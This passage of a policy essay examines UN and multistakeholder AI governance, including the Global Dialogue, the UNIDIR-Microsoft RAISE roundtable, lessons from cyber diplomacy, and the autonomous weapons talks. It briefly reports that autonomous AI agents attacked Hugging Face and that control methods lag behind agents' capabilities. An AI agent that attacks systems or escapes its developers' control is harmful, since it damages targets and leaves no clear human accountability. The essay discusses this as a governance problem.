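- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

States adopted the Global Digital Compact the same month, and it included the panel and the dialogue. It calls for a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" to AI with the participation of all stakeholders, as quoted in Derechos Digitales' *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co Chairs Procedural Recommendations* (2026). The Compact is not a treaty and has no penalty for governments that fail to act on it.

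Chris Sharrock, then Microsoft's vice president for UN affairs, welcomed the Compact in *Microsoft at the 79th session of United Nations General Assembly*. He said Microsoft was the only private company to have given its views at every opportunity open to outsiders during the negotiations. On AI, he supported a shared scientific understanding of risks and benefits, and rules that work together across borders. A year earlier, Larter had cited the UN's climate science panel as a possible model, so Microsoft had publicly favoured something like the scientific panel before states agreed to create it.

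But most of Sharrock's post is about access. He wrote that the benefits of AI should not go only to the richest countries, and listed the company's investments in infrastructure and training. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the same argument at a UN event covered by GZERO Media in a series that Microsoft sponsors. He said that guardrails were necessary but would not spread the benefits of AI without investment. This is probably true, and the argument also serves Microsoft's commercial interests because the company sells cloud computing.

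The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue by consensus in August 2025. The panel has 40 members and two co-chairs, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Tanner and colleagues summarise its preliminary report, published in July 2026. The panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. That may protect the panel's credibility, but it leaves governments to work out which policies to adopt.

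They had their first chance at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More than 1,000 other organisations took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. By contrast, states shut many such organisations out of the UN's permanent cyber forum. Openness was easier in Geneva because nobody was negotiating a binding text.

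The meeting produced no rules. Its main result was a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who identified four areas where views were converging. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them:

- AI has great promise as well as risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection.
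- No government or company can govern AI alone.

Few delegations would object to any of this, and none of it obliges a state or a developer to do anything in particular.

UN agencies also launched an improved online catalogue of their work on AI, with more than 1,000 entries and a page on training and fellowships. The catalogue is useful for a ministry that needs help, but it also shows how scattered the work is. In the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a UNESCO official said that only 87 initiatives involved more than one UN body.

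Participants wanted different things, which is part of the difficulty. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, sent a White House adviser who emphasised adoption and economic growth.

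The governments' interest in capacity also appears in AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which asks states to invest in energy, data centres and skills, and to keep their rules flexible, risk-based and compatible with one another. It favours market-driven standards, and none of its seven priorities is about safety.

Other groups thought the UN should go much further. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* called for the summary to include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called for money and measurable progress on commitments governments had already made. The South Centre's request is probably more realistic, since the Dialogue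 exists to share experience and discuss cooperation, and has no power to ban anything.

Microsoft has also joined a newer UN-linked body, the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU helped to launch in July 2026. Smith is one of its about 44 members, who include company executives and heads of state. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so it is again mostly about access.

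Tanner and colleagues describe a late-July forum where researchers and officials discussed the summer's meetings. Several saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for poorer countries to shape global AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing initiatives. The UN may not have long to prove itself in that role, because although the panel has a three-year term, the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York on 3–4 May 2027.

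## Do the lessons of cyber diplomacy carry over to AI?

Ciglic's lessons apply fairly well to how governments should behave, for instance when they use AI to hack or fight. They apply much less well to how companies should build and test their models, because cyber diplomacy has rarely dealt with that. No comparison of the two fields by Ciglic has surfaced, so the arguments here come from other people.

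### RAISE

Ciglic's work on cyber diplomacy and AI overlaps in RAISE, the roundtable that UNIDIR and Microsoft launched in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024. The public member list on UNIDIR's *RAISE* page has 26 names, including Ciglic's and Karimian's, but some members prefer not to be listed.

The members are an unusual mix. They include Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy, Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Others work for the Dutch foreign ministry, the defence ministries of Singapore and Kenya, the Red Cross, and universities and think tanks in countries including Ecuador and Pakistan. The industry members come from Microsoft, Hitachi, Fujitsu and some small AI firms, but none come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

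UNIDIR says that taking part implies no particular position on security and defence, so Ciglic's membership does not show what she thinks about military AI.

The first meeting concentrated on military uses, and its participants chose six themes:

- building a shared base of knowledge
- building trust
- the human element in the use of AI
- data practices
- managing a system over its whole life, from design to retirement
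- preventing AI from destabilising international security

Afina and Persi Paoli (2024) turned the discussion into a policy brief, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, for a summit on military AI in Seoul that September. UNIDIR and Microsoft also hosted a session there. Since then the main product has been a yearly conference in Geneva. UNIDIR counted nearly 500 participants at the first, in March 2025. It held the second in June 2026, after a series of webinars and short policy notes. Shen Jian, a Chinese disarmament ambassador, spoke at both, and a Russian diplomat joined a panel at the second.

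RAISE has not produced a norm or a code. Ciglic hoped it would lead to guidance that governments and companies could put into practice. The closest thing to that is UNIDIR (2026), a voluntary framework for companies that make military AI, which another part of the institute wrote with the UN's human rights office. RAISE can include Chinese and Russian experts in its discussions, which the G7 cannot, but its members do not commit their governments to anything.

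### The case for borrowing from cyber policy

Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025), in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, made the fullest published case for using cyber policy as a model for AI. They wrote it for the Paris Peace Forum, the organisation behind the Paris Call, in time for the AI summit in Paris that February. They argue that cyber policy is a better guide than nuclear or aviation rules because cyber and AI both change quickly and depend on much of the same infrastructure.

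The work drew on five workshops and a survey of 50 people from 20 countries, mostly in Europe and North America. The respondents were officials, companies, academics and campaigners from the Paris Call's own community, so they were more likely than most people to think that cyber policy offers useful lessons. Microsoft was one of three companies that funded the work. Its contributor was Nicholas Butts, director of global cybersecurity and AI policy. Ciglic is not listed as a contributor.

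Rice and Lindsey Curtet identified four achievements to build on:

- Forums that work by consensus have built some trust between states.
- States agree that international law applies in cyberspace.
- Companies, researchers and civil society have more of a role than they used to.
- Specialist groups cooperate on practical problems. The International Counter Ransomware Initiative has 68 members, and since 2017 an Interpol centre has sent more than 800 reports to police in over 150 countries.

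They also found four failings. The UN talks are slow, governments struggle to decide which threats matter most, overlapping rules have multiplied, and states that break the norms rarely face consequences. These findings roughly match Ciglic's own view that cyber diplomacy has been better at getting people to talk than at getting them to act.

The recommendations rest on a claim about AI and hacking. The experts at the workshops thought that AI would make attacks faster and more frequent and let more people carry them out, but would not change what attackers want or the damage they do, at least in the short term. If so, much of the existing law should still work. Rice and Lindsey Curtet therefore proposed a five-step test for governments:

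1. Check whether the risk falls within the scope of existing cybersecurity rules.
2. Assess whether those rules deal with all of it.
3. Identify any gaps, and ask whether changes to the existing rules could close them.
4. Compare the cost of adapting the old rules with the cost of writing new ones.
5. Choose one or the other, and plan how to carry it out.

For phishing emails written by AI, the test would probably end at the second step, because fraud is already a crime whoever drafts the message. An AI agent that breaks into a network without anyone having chosen the target is a harder case. It falls within the scope of cyber rules, but those rules generally assume that somebody meant to attack. Rice and Lindsey Curtet raise this problem themselves, warning that the link between a person's intent and the outcome weakens as agents interact.

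The test is sensible, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a new rule. It is also narrow. Rice and Lindsey Curtet designed it for hacking and only suggest that governments might later extend it to chemical, biological and nuclear risks. They left out harm from malfunctioning systems, so the test does not cover a developer that loses control of its own model.

Parts of the claim behind the test have held up better than others. In July 2026 the Paris Peace Forum and France held a discussion alongside the first plenary of the UN's Global Mechanism (transcript in the United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*). The head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, said that Anthropic's Mythos model could quickly find flaws in any kind of software. An official from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency said that attackers who once took weeks to exploit a flaw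 might now need days or hours. He also said that AI mostly finds existing weaknesses faster, which is close to what the workshops had concluded.

But speed alone can undermine a norm. Under one of the UN's eleven norms, states should encourage responsible reporting of software flaws, which works best if defenders have time to fix a flaw before attackers use it. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who runs UNIDIR's technology programme, named that norm as one whose context AI may be changing.

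### Microsoft's other models

Microsoft invited outside experts to a workshop and commissioned case studies for *Global Governance* (2024), its study of precedents for AI. The case studies cover international bodies in aviation, nuclear energy, particle physics, climate science and finance, but none is about cyberspace. Julia Morse, who wrote the chapter on governance theory, mentioned that some participants had suggested cybersecurity, given the international efforts there and "a perception of mixed results".

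Smith and Crampton wrote in the foreword that no single institution was the right model. They wanted international AI governance to control the most serious risks, ensure that national rules work together, and provide wide access to the benefits. The study set out four jobs for international bodies: to monitor severe risks, set common standards, build scientific agreement, and help more countries get access to the technology.

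The useful part for comparison is enforcement, where these regimes have tools that cyber diplomacy lacks:

| Field | How others check | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | The International Atomic Energy Agency uses inspections, samples, cameras and satellite images. | The UN Security Council can act. |
| Aviation | A UN agency audits safety, and states audit one another. | States can restrict access to their markets. |
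| Money laundering | Governments review one another's controls. | Countries lose business and reputation. |

Microsoft's proposals borrowed from these. Developers would have to notify their home government when they train a highly capable model, and governments would share some of that information with one another. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who use very large amounts of computing power, much as banks must do for customers who move large sums. Governments would also license those cloud companies, which would help verify that developers met international safety standards.

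These proposals are much tougher than anything in the UN's cyber norms. They would bind Microsoft, but as one of the largest sellers of computing power, it could afford a licence more easily than a smaller rival. The analogy has a weakness, which Microsoft partly concedes. Governments created the aviation agency as the Second World War was ending, when formal treaties had a better chance than they do now. AI models are also harder for inspectors to track than aircraft or uranium, because anyone with a copy of a model can duplicate it.

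### Whom would the rules bind?

Ciglic wants companies and civil society to have a guaranteed hearing but no vote. The case for a hearing is even stronger in AI, because a handful of companies build the most capable models and few governments can study one closely without their help. But companies already get into AI meetings without much trouble, while many governments are absent, and opening state talks to companies and civil society would do little for those governments. Rice and Lindsey Curtet cite a UN count of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, which found that seven countries had joined all seven and 118 had joined none.

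She complained that states agreed international law applies online without saying how, and there is a close parallel in AI. Even for cyberspace, only about 30 states and two regional organisations have published their positions on how the law applies. Southeast Asian governments had gone through the UN's 2015 norms one by one, asking what each required and what skills a country would need to follow it. The Singaporean official proposed doing this again for AI, asking what each norm means when AI is a tool, a target or a threat.

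Applying existing cyber norms to AI could settle some questions. For instance, many countries will rent AI from shared data centres abroad, and Persi Paoli asked how states should protect that infrastructure. The norm against damaging critical infrastructure seems like a good place to start.

The same approach fails when a company makes the important decision. A participant in the July discussion objected that the norms bind states, while states struggle to regulate the models that pose the threat. Pablo Rice, who chaired it, replied that the UN should connect its talks on state conduct with those on regulating firms, which it currently keeps separate. According to Persi Paoli, the organisers of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance avoided the word "security" altogether.

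Rice and Lindsey Curtet had more or less accepted this limit in 2025. They wrote that governments find it easier to discuss how people use a technology than to control innovation, and that international law should be adequate for AI as long as the discussion stays on use. A rule about which tests a model must pass before release doesn't meet that condition. That fits the narrow reading of Ciglic's remark that existing law will usually be enough.

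### Could anyone see a breach?

Ciglic also wants consequences for states that break norms, which requires someone to notice the breach and identify who was responsible. In cyberspace, the victim often sees the damage, but tying it to a government is difficult. With AI, how hard each step is depends on the kind of breach.

Misuse of a model that a company runs on its own servers can be easier to trace than an ordinary cyberattack. Rice and Lindsey Curtet point to reports in which Google and OpenAI linked some misuse of their models to particular groups, sometimes before any harm occurred. Most governments are less successful at identifying attackers, even after an attack. But a company can trace misuse this way only while the attacker uses its service, and someone who downloads an open model can run it without the developer seeing how it is used.

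If an AI developer skips a safety test it had promised to run, there may be no victim or visible damage, and the only people who know may be its employees. Criticism and sanctions, the usual penalties in cyber diplomacy, don't work against a breach that nobody outside the company has found. Aviation and nuclear energy are better models here because both have inspections, which the Hiroshima code lacks.

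AI agents make both problems worse. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reported in July 2026 that autonomous agents had attacked it. Its staff investigated with open models because the safeguards on commercial ones blocked the work. The staff could reconstruct the attack, but that does not settle who should be held responsible for an agent's choices, and the UN norms don't cover this.

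### Can the talks keep up?

The best evidence on how fast negotiations move comes from the talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The methods of cyber diplomacy ought to suit these weapons, since the rules would mostly bind states. Governments have discussed them for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a consensus-based treaty on especially harmful arms.

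In October 2026 Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed negotiating a treaty on AI weapons. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the plan set aside 15 days for negotiation in each of the next two years and called for a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted the draft a year earlier. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

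On 21 November states agreed only to start drafting rules and to continue until 2028, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia had blocked one, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from the United States also weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether the rules will be binding.

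The UN's cyber experts took 11 years from their first group to agree on the eleven voluntary norms, while the G7 agreed on its voluntary code for AI developers in about five months. The G7 is a small group of allies, and its code imposed no legal obligations. A decade or more seems a realistic guess for a binding rule that every government can veto.

Governments have given themselves two years to work on autonomous weapons, which is a very long time in AI. If the software tasks that AI agents can handle kept getting longer at the doubling rate the UN's scientific panel found, they would be between 11 and 64 times longer by the end of that period.

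Ciglic's argument for a permanent forum carries over well to AI, because governments will have to keep revising whatever they agree and the Global Dialogue is not yet permanent. However, neither a permanent forum nor a good first draft will solve the problem of the veto. Ciglic blamed many of the cybercrime convention's faults on its opening text, but Schialer's proposal was weakened after it was drafted. It originally included a commitment to negotiate a treaty, which governments removed within a month.

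Her preference for narrow definitions needs some adjustment for AI. A cybercrime treaty can define breaking into a computer once, because the act is much the same as it was 20 years ago, but what counts as a "highly capable" model keeps changing. When Microsoft published its study, the United States required notification for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while the EU set its threshold for systemic risk ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup>. Microsoft expected such thresholds to need revision as training became more efficient. An American academic in the Paris survey suggested expiry dates and compulsory reviews, which would let governments write precise definitions without making them permanent.

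Practical help for poorer countries is probably the easiest lesson to transfer, because cyber programmes already exist and Rice and Lindsey Curtet want funders to expand them. AI makes this help more urgent. Persi Paoli warned that governments were rushing to adopt AI in health care, courts and energy while treating security as an afterthought, and that security is very hard to add once a system is widely used.

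### Do company-backed forums favour soft rules?

Another lesson is that the UN should draw on work done by outside coalitions, which raises the question of who funds them. According to UNIDIR (2026), Microsoft co-sponsored the 2026 RAISE conference. Microsoft and eight governments also help to fund the UNIDIR programme behind RAISE, and the company has supported the Paris Peace Forum since 2018. Critics worry that forums like these will steer governments towards voluntary guidance because their sponsors prefer it to laws. Rice and Lindsey Curtet acknowledge concerns about conflicts of interest and lobbying for self-regulation.

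Their recommendations partly support the critics. The five-step test starts from existing rules, and they want governments to hold the users of AI responsible as well as its developers, which developers would presumably welcome. But they do not quite make the case for self-regulation that a sponsor might have wanted. They call for developers to disclose misuse, speak well of mandatory reporting, and note that most respondents thought their own countries regulated AI too little.

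The usual defence is that governments lack the expertise to do this alone. Gosia Loj of UNIDIR called it "absolutely indispensable" to involve the technology community from the outset, as quoted in Global Issues' *AI’s ‘Oppenheimer moment’* (2025). She is right that diplomats need technical advice, and that is a reason to hear from companies, but it doesn't follow that companies should fund the forum or supply most of the evidence.

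At the July discussion, Rice said that the evidence on AI and hacking came mostly from the private sector. Hugging Face's speaker argued that this matters because companies selling the most powerful models have a commercial interest in making them seem central to cybersecurity. The speaker said others had used models small enough to run on a phone to reproduce much of what Mythos found, but admitted that Hugging Face has an interest too, since it promotes open models. Governments without their own experts would have trouble judging between the two accounts.

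The autonomous weapons talks suggest that the critics overestimate the sponsors' influence, at least on military questions. Russia and the United States had their own reasons to resist binding rules. The objection is more persuasive for rules on developers, because the sponsors would have to follow those rules and know far more than the officials they negotiate with.

More public money would help with both problems. At a session covered in Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025), He, the Chinese RAISE member, said such platforms were hard to fund. Governments could also pay for their own testing, and Microsoft's study recommended a network of public AI safety institutes to develop common tests and standards. Persi Paoli thought that even perfect rules for admitting outsiders to the UN's cyber forum would not be enough, because it meets for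 about ten days a year, and he urged governments to gather expertise at home and in their regions and bring it to the forum.
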